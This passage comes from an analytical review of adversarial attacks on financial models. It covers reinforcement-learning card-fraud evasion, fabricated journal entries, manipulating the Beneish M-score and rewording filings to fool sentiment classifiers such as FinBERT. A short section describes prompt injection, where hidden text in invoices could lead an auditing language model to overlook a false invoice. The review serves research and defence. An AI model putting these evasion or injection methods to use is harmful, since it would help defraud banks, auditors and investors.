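The last two rows are closest to the situation of an ordinary card thief, who sees neither the card's history nor the terminal's. The neural network blocked about 60 of the first 300 payments and only about 60 of the next 3,700. If the fraudster loses one card for every blocked payment, they lose about 120 cards to make 3,880 successful payments. Against the random forest, they lose about 2,880 cards to make 1,120.

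Even the 28% success rate against the random forest may have little to do with learning. The detector already missed 18% of ordinary frauds in the test data (a recall of 0.82), and mimicry succeeded 26% of the time without learning anything from the bank.

On the public dataset of real card payments from 2013, FRAUD-RLA did better against the random forest. With half the columns hidden and another quarter fixed, it averaged 0.64 over 4,000 attempts, compared with 0.34 for mimicry. However, the columns are anonymous, and the researchers chose at random which ones to hide or fix.

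### How strong the claim for FRAUD-RLA is

Lunghi and colleagues state that their experiments show FRAUD-RLA to be the most effective attack on card-fraud detection, but they tested it only against mimicry. Across synthetic and real payments, they compared the two attacks in 34 combinations of detector and hidden or fixed fields. Mimicry had the higher average in 14 of them after 300 attempts and in 8 after 4,000. It was ahead in all nine combinations for the random forest on synthetic payments after both 300 and 1,000 attempts.

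Mimicry had an advantage, because it started with a sample of payments and the paper reports its best version for each case. It also tended to do better when the attacker controlled most fields, which Lunghi and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Even so, a fraudster with a small sample and a few hundred cards would sometimes do better with mimicry, the simpler method.

Other researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to this problem. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) used a dataset of nearly 86 million card transactions from a financial institution. El-Awady (2021), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment*, trained a simulated fraudster to find the most likely way past a simple classifier and a set of business rules. The FRAUD-RLA experiments include neither method, so they can't show which of the three learns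 fastest. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) acknowledge in a later review that there are few attacks to compare.

The simulated bank was also simpler than a real one, though not every simplification helped the attacker. The researchers trained and tested the detectors on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. On the synthetic data, the random forest's precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.82 imply that it flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments. If 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, as in the real dataset, it would flag about 31 genuine payments for every fraud it caught. A bank would probably have to raise the threshold for flagging a payment, which would make evasion easier.

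The rule-based filter was probably too weak. It rejected payments with any value among the most extreme 10% in the training data, but it can hardly have covered the hidden fields, because checking even one of them would have rejected about a tenth of typical payments and made a 97% success rate almost impossible. Real systems use such fields heavily. For example, in Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data*, a small decision tree trained on real payments picked out cards with more than 13 payments in the previous 24 hours at recently compromised terminals.

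FRAUD-RLA's attempts would never trigger that pattern, because each one comes with a new set of known and hidden features, so one fraud doesn't raise the card's payment count for the next. The simulation also returns every result immediately, so investigators never block a card after an accepted payment.

The detector also stayed the same for all 4,000 attempts. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that combines several risk scores and adapts to attackers. Such a system could change while the program was still learning. But Carminati and colleagues warn that if the bank retrains its model with undetected frauds treated as genuine payments, an attacker could gradually shift the model in their favour.

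The program also gets the same reward for a €5 payment as for a €500 one, so the reward doesn't steer it toward larger amounts. In the toy model, which accepts anything below €450 at a new merchant, a program could reach a perfect score by spending €20 each time. A tester who cares about losses could multiply the reward by the amount, but the published success rates don't show how well the attack would work with that reward.

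Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA isn't ready to use against a real system. It doesn't handle categories such as card type, and it ignores limits on how often a fraudster can pay without raising an alarm.

### What criminals are known to do

Criminals send payment systems large numbers of automated queries. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes enumeration, a form of card testing in which programs use online purchases to guess a card's number, security code or expiry date. A correct guess reveals that the card details are valid, but not where the decision boundary of the bank's fraud model lies. A refusal may only mean that the code was wrong.

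The Paypers' *Visa announces generative AI-powered fraud solution* puts losses from card testing at $1.1 billion a year and reports that 33% of the accounts identified through card testing suffered fraud within five days. Zeng and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $33.41 billion in losses from all card fraud worldwide in 2024, which would make card testing about 3% of the total.

Card testing rose 35% in the year to the first half of 2026, while the resulting losses fell 21.4%, according to Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026). Visa, which sells blocking tools, credits better blocking for the drop in losses.

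There is much less evidence that criminals learn to evade fraud models. Visa reports that criminals use AI to test payment controls, and Investing News Network's *Visa Report* adds that they modify their tactics in real time. That could equally describe a program like FRAUD-RLA or a script that retries a refused payment with a smaller amount. *Fraud Scan Day*, from the payment processor Worldline, describes fraudsters as more patient and focused on fewer, larger frauds. They may have learned what gets through, or Worldline may be blocking more of the small frauds.

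Card testing is therefore well documented, but neither Visa's nor Worldline's statements establish that any fraudster has trained a program on a bank's accept-or-block answers. Overall fraud rates can't show whether this has happened. FICO's *Quiet Consistency Amid Continental Shifts* cites a Bank of Italy figure of €18 of fraud per €100,000 of card spending in the first half of 2025, which measures how much fraud occurred but not how it got past the banks' checks. Banks may also not disclose such cases, since confidentiality already limits what they share with researchers.

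A shortage of cards wouldn't stop every criminal group. In late November 2026, security researchers found a server holding the details of 400,250 stolen cards that were still valid, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen*. The 2,880 refusals in the random-forest simulation would use up less than 1% of them. However, the thieves had used AI tools to break into payment companies, not to study a fraud model.

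Criminals can also avoid the problem of hidden features by persuading people to authorise payments themselves, and Visa (2026) reports that they increasingly use AI to do this. Such payments can look legitimate to a bank's controls because the real customer approves them (Help Net Security, *The new economics of fraud*, 2026).

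## Audit analytics: fabricated journal entries and adjusted statements

A card thief learns how a fraud model behaves by risking stolen cards. Someone who falsifies their employer's accounts gets far fewer chances to see how the auditor's software reacts, perhaps one a year, but can read most of the records it will examine and may have written some of them.

A journal entry records one business event as matching debits and credits. If a company buys €5,000 of timber on credit, its accountant debits €5,000 to inventory, because the company now owns the timber, and credits the same amount to accounts payable, because it owes the supplier. The entry also includes a date, a document type and the user who posted it. The financial statements summarise these entries, so false entries make the statements false.

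Managers can post false journal entries even in a company with good controls, because they can override those controls. Auditors therefore have to test journal entries however low they think this risk is. The US requirement is in auditing standard AS 2401, which staff at the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), explain in *Audit Focus* (2025). The international counterpart is *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and it applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to gather evidence that the list of entries is complete, select entries made at the end of the period for testing, consider testing earlier ones, and ask the people who prepare the accounts about anything unusual.

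### How software selects entries

A large company can post several hundred million journal entries, so auditors use software to choose which ones to examine. The simplest programs apply red-flag tests, which are rules based on known frauds. PCAOB staff list common warning signs, such as entries in seldom-used accounts, entries by people who don't usually make them, late entries with little explanation, and round amounts. Other programs use statistics. Benford's law, for example, predicts that about 30% of the amounts in many kinds of data begin with the digit 1, so a large departure from that share may deserve a closer look.

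In *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of unusual entry. A global anomaly has a rare value in a single field, such as a posting at 3 a.m. Red-flag tests find such entries but also flag many harmless ones, such as year-end adjustments. A local anomaly combines common values in a rare way. The researchers consider it more likely to be fraud, because a fraudster tries to imitate ordinary activity.

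Autoencoders can find both kinds. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each entry into a few numbers and then rebuilds the entry from them. The compressed form has too little room for every detail, so the network learns the patterns that most entries share and rebuilds unusual entries badly.

Suppose a ledger contains 6,000 supplier invoices, all posted to the materials account, and 4,000 payroll entries, all posted to wages except one, which is posted to materials. Payroll entries and materials postings are both common, so a test for rare values misses this entry. When the autoencoder rebuilds it, it gives wages a high probability and materials only 0.05. The error for that field is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, compared with −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for an ordinary payroll entry. The auditor reviews the entries with the largest errors first.

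Schreyer and colleagues used an adversarial autoencoder that sorts the compressed entries into clusters, each corresponding to a type of business process, such as payments to suppliers. Their anomaly score combines an entry's reconstruction error with its distance from the nearest cluster centres. The clusters are meant to help auditors explain, in court if necessary, why they tested one entry and ignored another.

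### Fabricating entries that fit the pattern

A network that can rebuild ordinary entries can also generate new ones. In a second paper that year, *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers describe an employee who extracts the company's entries, trains an adversarial autoencoder on them and posts artificial entries to hide a fraud. They call the attack black-box because the employee can't see inside the auditor's tools. The employee doesn't query those tools either, so the attack is a form of mimicry.

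The researchers used 307,457 entry lines from one financial year of a real company's accounting system and 533,009 lines of synthetic data. They describe both as journal entries, but the synthetic data came from PaySim, a simulator of mobile-money payments. For the real company, the network compressed each line into two numbers and arranged the results in a grid of 25 clusters. The employee can pick a point in the supplier-invoice cluster and have the network turn it into a new invoice line. Moving the point slightly might change the amount while leaving the account the same.

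In one example, an employee replaces a suspicious entry, an invoice for $47,632.45 that exceeds the company's $25,000 approval limit, with five smaller invoices, the largest for $19,052.98. The five add up to exactly the original amount and, to the nearest cent, are 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% of it. The other fields shown are unchanged. A neural network would be unlikely to produce such round percentages on its own, so the researchers may have set the amounts themselves. In any case, an employee could split an invoice this way with a calculator.

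In the other example, an employee tries to hide a suspicious $8,920 payment among similar ones. The payment stands out because the company rarely uses the account it was posted to, so the employee adds 15 artificial payments to the same account. This could defeat a rule that flags accounts with fewer than 10 entries. It might not defeat an autoencoder, because 16 lines out of more than 307,000 are still very rare. If the auditor trains the autoencoder on the same ledger, the added lines also become training data, which makes this partly a poisoning attack.

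Neither example shows that the attack fools an auditor. The main text doesn't report any red-flag test, statistical test or autoencoder run on the fabricated entries. The evidence that they look normal comes from the attacker's own network, which checks whether each pair of compressed numbers falls where it should for ordinary entries. The researchers could have tried the detector from the other 2019 paper. That detector uses the same type of network as the attack, though, so one with a different design would have been a harder test.

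The fabricated lines may also break basic accounting rules, because the network generates them one at a time and a complete entry needs matching debits and credits. The paper prints four of the 15 artificial payments, and those four average about $8,290. If the others are similar, the employee has recorded about $124,000 of payments that never happened, and the cash balance in the company's books will no longer match its bank statement.

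### A published formula needs no queries

An attacker who wants to fool the Beneish M-score doesn't need to imitate anything, because the formula is public. Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor, published it in the 1990s. It multiplies each of eight ratios by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

M = −4.84 + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈,

where R₁ to R₈ are the ratios in the table below and w₁ to w₈ are their weights.

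A score above −1.78 marks a company as a likely manipulator. The model is a probit, which converts the score into a probability using the cumulative normal curve (CFA Institute, 2013). The cut-off of −1.78 corresponds to a probability of only about 3.8%.

The table gives each ratio's weight and meaning, and shows how two hypothetical frauds would change the ratio. Before the fraud, the company has sales of $100m, a cost of goods sold of $70m, receivables (money customers owe) of $10m and total assets of $100m, all unchanged from last year. Each fraud adds $10m to profit, ignoring tax. In one, the company records $10m of fake sales on credit. In the other, it overstates inventory by $10m, which lowers the cost of goods sold.

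| Ratio | What it measures | Weight | Honest accounts | False sales | False inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI | Receivables relative to sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.92 | 1 | 1.82 | 1 |
| GMI | Gross margin, last year ÷ this year | 0.528 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| AQI | Share of assets other than current assets and property, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SGI | Sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.892 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
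| DEPI | Depreciation rate, last year ÷ this year | 0.115 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SGAI | Selling and administrative costs relative to sales, this year ÷ last year | −0.172 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| TATA | (Net income − operating cash flow) ÷ total assets | 4.679 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| LVGI | Debt relative to assets, this year ÷ last year | −0.327 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| **M-score** | | | **−2.48** | **−1.30** | **−2.19** |

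The M-score flags the false sales but not the false inventory, even though both add the same profit. A manager can work this out in a spreadsheet before filing. Rewording a report to improve its sentiment score doesn't change the M-score, which uses only figures from the accounts.

The model misses some real frauds even without any such optimisation. In *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research* (2023), Beneish gives scores of −2.65 for WorldCom in 2001 and −2.11 for Carillion in 2016, both of which the model misses, and −1.16 for Wirecard in 2017, which it flags.

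Beneish also doubts that auditors would use this kind of model, including his own M-score. In data covering 1979 to 2016, a model that catches 70% of frauds and wrongly flags 40% of honest companies would flag 217 frauds and about 54,400 honest cases, so only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. He estimates that investigating the false alarms would cost auditors $65 billion, while catching the frauds would save them $34 billion. He concludes that such models are too expensive for auditors but that the M-score can benefit investors. Fooling the M-score is therefore more likely to mislead an investor than an auditor.

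### Raising earnings while lowering the score

Both invented frauds raised the M-score, which makes it harder for an attacker to raise profits and lower the score at the same time. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) tried to do both in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*. They used earnings per share (EPS) as their profit target, which is net income minus preferred dividends, divided by the number of ordinary shares.

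Their attack, MVMO, concentrates on whichever goal is going worse. For each goal, let d be the change since the start, with a negative d meaning progress. The program calculates

χ = sign(d) · ln(1 + |d|),

which shrinks large changes so that neither goal dominates because of its scale. It then weights each goal in proportion to e^χ and follows the gradient of the weighted sum. Suppose EPS has risen by $3 but the M-score has also risen by 0.5. Then χ is −ln 4 for EPS and ln 1.5 for the M-score, so the weights are in the ratio 0.25 to 1.5. The program gives six-sevenths of the weight to lowering the M-score.

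The researchers worked with accountants and a lawyer to decide which figures the program could change. Most changes come in pairs, such as higher sales with higher receivables. The program then recalculates every total that depends on the changed figures. No basic figure can change by more than a set percentage.

The data were 979 annual reports from 402 US companies with confirmed fraud. The table shows how often EPS rose and the M-score fell in the same report. The standard attack, which targets only EPS, was the most successful of the alternatives. The last two columns give the average changes under MVMO.

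| Limit on each change | Standard attack | MVMO | EPS | M-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 49% | +33% | −9% |
| 10% | 12% | 61% | +43% | −12% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% | +52% | −14% |
| 40% | 9% | 64% | +58% | −16% |

Zeng and colleagues give a figure of about 50% in their survey, which matches the paper's abstract, but its detailed results range from 49% to 66%. They also describe the reporting scenarios as simulated, although the reports were real and only the alterations were simulated.

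MVMO finds about 20 times as many successful attacks as a method that averages the two goals, but only four to seven times as many as the attack on EPS alone. The abstract's claim of a 20-fold improvement over "standard methods" therefore holds only for the first comparison.

The claim that companies could inflate earnings by 100–200% also needs care. Because earnings can be negative, Raff and colleagues use the relative percent difference,

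RPD = (new − old) / [(|new| + |old|) / 2].

The RPD can never exceed 200%, and it equals 200% whenever a loss becomes a profit, however small. A change from a loss of one cent a share to a profit of one cent, for example, counts as a 200% increase. For a company that was already profitable, an RPD of 100% means that earnings tripled, and the average of 58% means that they rose by about 81%.

Success doesn't require the M-score to cross −1.78 either. A fall from −1.00 to −1.10 counts, though the model still flags the company. The false inventory in the toy example would count as a failure because it raised the score from −2.48 to −2.19, even though the model never flags the company. The average fall of 16% would take a company from −1.60 to about −1.87, so the model would no longer flag it, but a company that began at −1.40 would reach only about −1.64. An investor who relies on the cut-off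 would need to know how many companies crossed it, but the paper doesn't report this.

The altered reports may not all be valid. The paper describes paired changes as equal in dollars, so that taking $1 off the cost of goods sold adds $1 to inventory. But the printed formula multiplies each figure by a percentage. If the cost of goods sold is $70m and inventory is $10m, a 10% change takes $7m off the cost of goods sold but adds only $1m to inventory. Unless the researchers' code differs from the formula, profit would rise by more than assets and the balance sheet wouldn't balance.

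The formula also covers all of a company's years together, so the program can use the next year's data to choose changes for the current one, whereas a real manager files each report without knowing the future. The companies had also committed fraud, so some reports were probably false before the program altered them.

MVMO is a white-box attack because it uses the gradient of the score. That would be a demanding assumption for a secret model, but anyone can calculate the gradient of a published formula. The S-score, a fraud model that uses three ratios, provides a better test of what happens without this knowledge. Raff and colleagues checked whether reports altered to lower the M-score also lowered the S-score, although Zeng and colleagues write that the study doesn't test transfer between models. The S-score fell in 53–56% of cases. Raff and colleagues find this encouraging for an attacker,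 but changes unrelated to the S-score would lower it about half the time. When the program also had the S-score formula, it achieved all three goals in up to 63% of cases.

### What a company learns from one audit

When an auditor asks for supporting documents for certain entries, the company learns which ones attracted attention and can infer something about the auditor's software. This resembles decision-only feedback, except that the company receives the answers all at once.

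Suppose the auditor examines every manual entry above a secret amount between €0 and €80,000. An insider who gets one answer a year would need four years to narrow the range to €5,000 by bisection. But if the company has genuine manual entries of €5,000, €10,000 and so on up to €75,000, the insider can narrow it just as far from a single list of the auditor's requests, without posting anything false.

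Real requests are harder to interpret, because auditors combine rules with their own judgement and may add random samples. If the auditor doesn't ask about an entry, the software may not have flagged it, or the auditor may have chosen not to pursue it. The answers also come too late to use in the year under audit. The auditor may use different tests the following year, since *ISA 240 (Revised)* requires an element of unpredictability in the choice of procedures.

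An insider can learn much more without any feedback. PCAOB staff's list of warning signs is public, as is the code for the detector in Schreyer and colleagues' paper. Fraudsters in other settings usually have to train a surrogate on old or borrowed data, but the insider has the ledger that the auditor will analyse. If the auditor used the published detector, the insider could train a close copy and test false entries against the copy before posting them. The insider would need a margin for error, because neural networks start training from random values and the auditor may use different settings, so the copy wouldn't match exactly.

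"Query-only" is therefore a poor description of an attack on an audit. An insider usually knows a great deal and can make very few queries, which is the opposite of what the term implies. A realistic test would give the attacker the whole ledger and the type of tool, withhold the auditor's settings and choice of samples, and allow one set of answers a year. Neither the journal-entry experiment nor the MVMO experiment works this way.

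### Instructions hidden in documents

Auditors also examine invoices and contracts, and a language model can quickly extract amounts and terms from them. But the model receives both the auditor's instructions and the document as text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. The attacker could be a supplier or the company being audited, and the inserted text might be invisible to a person reading the page.

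Zeng and colleagues include prompt injection in their survey and distinguish attacks that alter characters from those that alter words or phrases. The harms they list for character-level attacks are unintended disclosure of information and actions that require special permission. An auditor would worry more about a model overlooking a false invoice, and success at extracting information is weak evidence that an attacker could cause such an error. Zeng and colleagues also caution that attacks on language-model agents are developing faster than peer review.

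A tester could give the model documents with known errors, both with and without the inserted text. As with fraud classifiers, the attack should count as having succeeded only on errors that the model catches without the text and misses with it.

Hidden text is risky for the attacker because it stays in the document as evidence. *ISA 240 (Revised)* requires auditors to investigate further if they have reason to believe that a document may not be authentic, and invisible instructions would seem to give them such a reason.

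### What evidence from outside the company can catch

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't help a company get past an audit, because auditors don't rely on ratios alone. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* mentions third-party confirmations, specialists and documents from independent sources as possible responses to fraud risk. These checks would work better against some of MVMO's changes than against others.

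| Change to the accounts | Effect on profit | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sales and receivables | Increases it | Ask the customers what they owe |
| Cost of goods sold moved to inventory | Increases it | Count the stock |
| Maintenance recorded as new property | Increases it | Inspect the property and the invoices |
| Depreciation changed | Changes it | Recalculate it from the asset records |
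| Cost of goods sold moved to administrative or staff costs | None | Review how the company classified its costs |
| Short-term debt recorded as long-term | None | Ask the lender when payment is due |

Invented sales or inventory are the easiest changes to check from outside, because a customer can deny owing the money and an auditor can see that a warehouse is half empty. Moving costs between categories leaves less outside evidence, since a supplier's invoice shows what the company paid but may not show which category the cost belongs in. Moving costs can also lower the M-score without adding to profit, so it could help hide another change.

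Outside evidence can also be false. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from Australia's auditing standards board, warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. For example, a customer who is part of the fraud will confirm a debt that doesn't exist.

Auditors don't always follow up on what their software flags. PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors of smaller public companies tested none of the journal entries that met their own fraud criteria, so a suspicious entry could trigger every warning and still go unexamined. Others didn't check that the list of entries was complete, so a fraudster could leave an entry off it.

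## Rewording text to change a sentiment score

Auditors can check a company's figures against outside evidence, but the company chooses the words around those figures. Many investors use software to turn the words into a sentiment score, so a company can try to raise its score by rewording the text without changing any figures.

### From words to a score

The simplest scoring method counts words. Before 2011, researchers relied on a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that nearly three-quarters of the words it marks as negative, such as "liability", usually aren't negative in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and it became the leading list for sentiment-scoring software. Cao and colleagues' paper, *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*,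 uses the list's publication to study how companies write for machines.

The score is a simple ratio:

negative share = 100 × negative words ÷ all words.

The invented sentence "Sales declined last quarter because of late deliveries from two suppliers" has 11 words. Two of them, "declined" and "late", are on Loughran and McDonald's list of negative words, so the score is 18.2%. A company could report the same news as "Sales were lower last quarter because two suppliers delivered after the agreed date." None of these 13 words is on the list, so the score falls to 0%.

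Removing two negative words from a long document hardly changes its score. US filings average 1.63 negative words per 100, or 163 in a 10,000-word report, and removing two lowers the score to 1.61. Changing an annual report's score noticeably therefore takes many edits, whereas rewording one sentence can be enough for a headline.

Counting words also produces wrong scores when nobody is trying to manipulate them. "The inquiry found no misstatement" is good news, but two of its five words are on the negative list. According to *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026), most news-sentiment indicators still count words and only partly capture context and negation.

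Transformer classifiers take context into account. The best known is FinBERT, a name shared by several financial versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. FinBERT splits a sentence x into pieces of words and calculates numbers for each piece that depend on the other pieces. It condenses the result into a list of 768 numbers, h(x), known as an embedding. A final layer then calculates a score for each label k (positive, negative or neutral):

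s_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k,

where w_k and b_k are constants learned in training. The label with the highest score wins. Suppose a sentence scores 2.0 for negative, 1.4 for neutral and −0.5 for positive, which corresponds to probabilities of about 61%, 34% and 5%. A rewording has to close a gap of only 0.6 to make the answer neutral, but a gap of 2.5 to make it positive.

Sentiment-scoring methods often agree on ordinary text. The European Central Bank (2026) scored two decades of its own Financial Stability Review with a word list, FinBERT and a prompted language model, and the scores broadly moved together. But nobody had written those reports to fool a classifier, so the agreement doesn't show that the three methods are equally hard to fool.

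### Defeating a word list

*Sentiment Spin* (Leippold, 2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite negative sentences from the Financial Phrase Bank, a public collection of financial news sentences that people have labelled as positive, negative or neutral. According to its abstract, the rewrites worked against keyword-based scoring in close to 99% of cases, while context-aware models such as BERT remained robust.

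The word list is public, like the formula for the Beneish M-score, so the attack needs no queries. There are many ways to say that sales fell, so a success rate near 99% is unsurprising. But the figure is meaningful only if the rewritten sentences still report bad news, because a rewrite that turned a loss into a profit would also avoid the listed words.

This experiment provides only limited evidence that BERT is robust, because the attack targeted keyword methods, which requires avoiding listed words rather than finding sentences that BERT misclassifies. Leippold later attacked transformer classifiers directly, with very different results.

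### How companies changed their filings after 2011

Companies have good reason to think that software reads their reports. Automated downloads of US annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to about 165 million in 2016 (78%), according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Cao and colleagues counted a download as automated if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that fetched filings of more than 50 companies in a day. They treat the count as an upper limit on machine reading, since some downloaded filings may never be analysed.

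The researchers then tested whether companies with many machine readers changed their wording once the 2011 list was available. They used an event study with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose the negative share fell from 1.70 to 1.50 at companies with many machine readers and from 1.70 to 1.60 at companies with few. The fall of 0.10 shared by both groups could have any cause, such as a better economy. The additional fall of 0.10 in the first group is the estimated effect of machine readers.

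The study applied this idea to filings from 2004 to 2016 with a regression:

N = β₁(D × Post) + β₂D + controls + company effects + year effects.

N is a filing's negative share, and D is the logarithm of the average number of automated downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Post is 1 from 2012 onwards and 0 up to 2010, and the researchers left out 2011. β₁ therefore measures how much more the negative share fell after 2011 at companies whose filings had more automated downloads.

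An increase of one standard deviation in D, which is nearly a sixfold increase in downloads, went with an extra fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of negative words. In a 10,000-word filing, that is about 10 fewer negative words out of 163. The use of negative words from the Harvard dictionary didn't fall in the same way, as it should have if the companies had less bad news to report. Until 2010, companies with many machine readers and companies with few had also followed similar trends.

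Some doubts remain about the cause. The words that companies dropped most include "restatement" and "restructuring", and these events may have become rarer as companies recovered from the financial crisis. However, adding restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives to the regression didn't change the result much. The date is also a less precise cutoff than it seems, because Loughran and McDonald's paper had circulated online since 2009. But it had only 10 citations before 2011 and 243 by 2013, so few companies are likely to have used the list before 2011.

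In a second test, the researchers studied the effect of BERT's arrival in 2018. Download records had stopped by then, so they instead measured the share of each company owned by investors with AI capabilities. Companies with more such investors reduced the share of sentences that FinBERT labels as negative. This evidence is weaker because the data end in 2019 and exclude 2018, leaving only one year after BERT's arrival. The version of FinBERT used in the test also dates from 2020, so companies could not have tried their drafts on it.

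The study measured only the count of negative words, so it doesn't prove deception. The count falls when a company adapts to the software by reporting a restatement in words missing from the list, which may be perfectly lawful. It also falls when a company misleads its investors by leaving the restatement out. Companies that faced a higher risk of lawsuits cut their negative words less, which suggests that legal risk limits how far they go. Companies that soon needed to raise money cut them more.

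There is some direct evidence that companies reword text deliberately. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, received coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues also cite reports that investor-relations departments test drafts on software before publication, which amounts to testing an attack on a surrogate model.

### Swapping one word at a time

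Removing listed words is rarely enough to fool a transformer, so researchers developed ways to search for the words that matter to a particular model. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known early example. It needs only score feedback. It first removes each word in turn and measures how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of word i = p(x) − p(x without word i),

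where p is the model's probability for that label. Starting with the most important word, it then tries substitutes with similar meanings until the label changes. A filter discards substitutes that are the wrong part of speech or that make the sentence as a whole too different from the original.

For the invented sentence about late deliveries, scoring the original and the 11 shortened versions takes 12 queries, and trying 20 substitutes for each of three words takes another 60. An attacker can easily make these 72 queries on a model they run privately, but cannot make them if the only target is an investor's internal system.

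Substituting single words works badly in finance, where many ordinary words have technical meanings. For example, "curiosity" is close to "interest" in general English, but it can't replace "interest" in "interest rate". Newer attacks avoid this problem by having a language model rewrite the whole sentence.

### Rewriting whole sentences

Leippold and Can Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT, a larger language model adapted to finance. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published a version in 2026. The blogger tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reviews that version and describes the method:

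1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts.
2. A program ranks them by how similar each one is to the original according to GPT-4o, divided by how similar it is according to the target.
3. GPT-4o checks whether the best candidates, up to three per sentence, keep the original sentiment.

The ratio in the second step ranks a paraphrase higher when its similarity to the original is high under GPT-4o and low under the target model. A paraphrase with similarities of 0.95 under GPT-4o and 0.90 under the target scores 1.06, while one with 0.93 and 0.60 scores 1.55.

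The table gives the results from the review, which reports FinGPT's rates on the last two datasets only approximately.

| Dataset | FinBERT answers changed | FinGPT answers changed | FinGPT, positive to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrase Bank | 30% | 22% | Most common change |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | Low forties | 35% of positive answers |
| SEntFiN, financial news | 50% | Low forties | 36% of positive answers |

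Fewer than 11% of FinGPT's positive answers became negative on any dataset. FinBERT reversed its answers more often, with a positive-to-negative rate of over 20% on the Financial Phrase Bank. It is unclear from the review whether this rate is a share of positive sentences or of changed answers. The direction of a change matters a great deal to an investor, because the opposite label reverses a signal that a neutral label would only remove.

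Both models had trained on the Financial Phrase Bank, which probably explains why the attacks were less effective there. Even so, FinBERT's accuracy on it fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. *Tripping up sentiment indicators*, a post on the blog klementoninvesting, puts the typical results at about 40% of answers changed and accuracy down by about 20%. These figures can differ because a changed answer isn't always a new mistake, since the model may have been wrong to begin with.

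*An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, a master's thesis by Can Türetken (2024), measures its earlier results by mean absolute error, which reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the labels are coded as −1, 0 and 1, a change from positive to negative adds twice as much error as a change from positive to neutral, whereas a flip rate counts both changes equally.

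The successful rewrites show which wording affects the classifiers' labels. According to tommijohnsen, FinBERT labels a shrinking loss positive when the sentence says the loss "narrowed", but may label it negative when the loss "fell". A forecast that sales will "be between" two figures is labeled neutral, but changing "be" to "fall" makes the label negative. Comparisons of two figures also cause errors when no word such as "up" or "down" gives the direction.

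### What the attacker needs to know

The working paper and the thesis call the attack white-box, whereas tommijohnsen calls it "pure black-box". They differ because of the ranking step, which compares the target's embeddings of two sentences. A service that returns only "positive" or "negative" doesn't reveal those embeddings. Writing the paraphrases and checking their sentiment require only GPT-4o, and the attack uses no gradients or true labels. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) also includes the target's embedding in its mathematical version of the attack.

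A model is less protected from this attack than the term "white-box" implies. FinBERT is public, so anyone can calculate its embeddings. An attacker who can see only a model's labels could also skip the ranking, submit all 25 paraphrases and check the ones that change the answer. This would take 25 queries per sentence and find every successful rewrite that the ranking would have found.

If a private model accepts no queries, the attacker would have to prepare rewrites on FinBERT and rely on them also working on the private model. Neither the working paper's abstract nor the review reports a test of whether rewrites transfer between FinBERT and FinGPT. The 22% to 54% success rates therefore apply to attacks prepared for the model under test, and the rate against an investor's own version could be much lower.

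*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reports a much higher success rate of 93.4% in tests that include FinBERT and the Financial Phrase Bank. Their attack searches a continuous space for effective pieces of text, then turns the result into fluent sentences. The higher rate could come from a better search or from rewrites that stray further from the original meaning.

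### Whether the rewrite keeps its meaning

A classifier should change its answer when a rewrite changes the sentiment of the news, so every success rate in this field depends on a judgment that the original and the rewrite have the same sentiment. In the 2024 attack, GPT-4o both wrote the sentences and judged them. If it misses a shift in meaning while writing, it may miss the same shift while checking.

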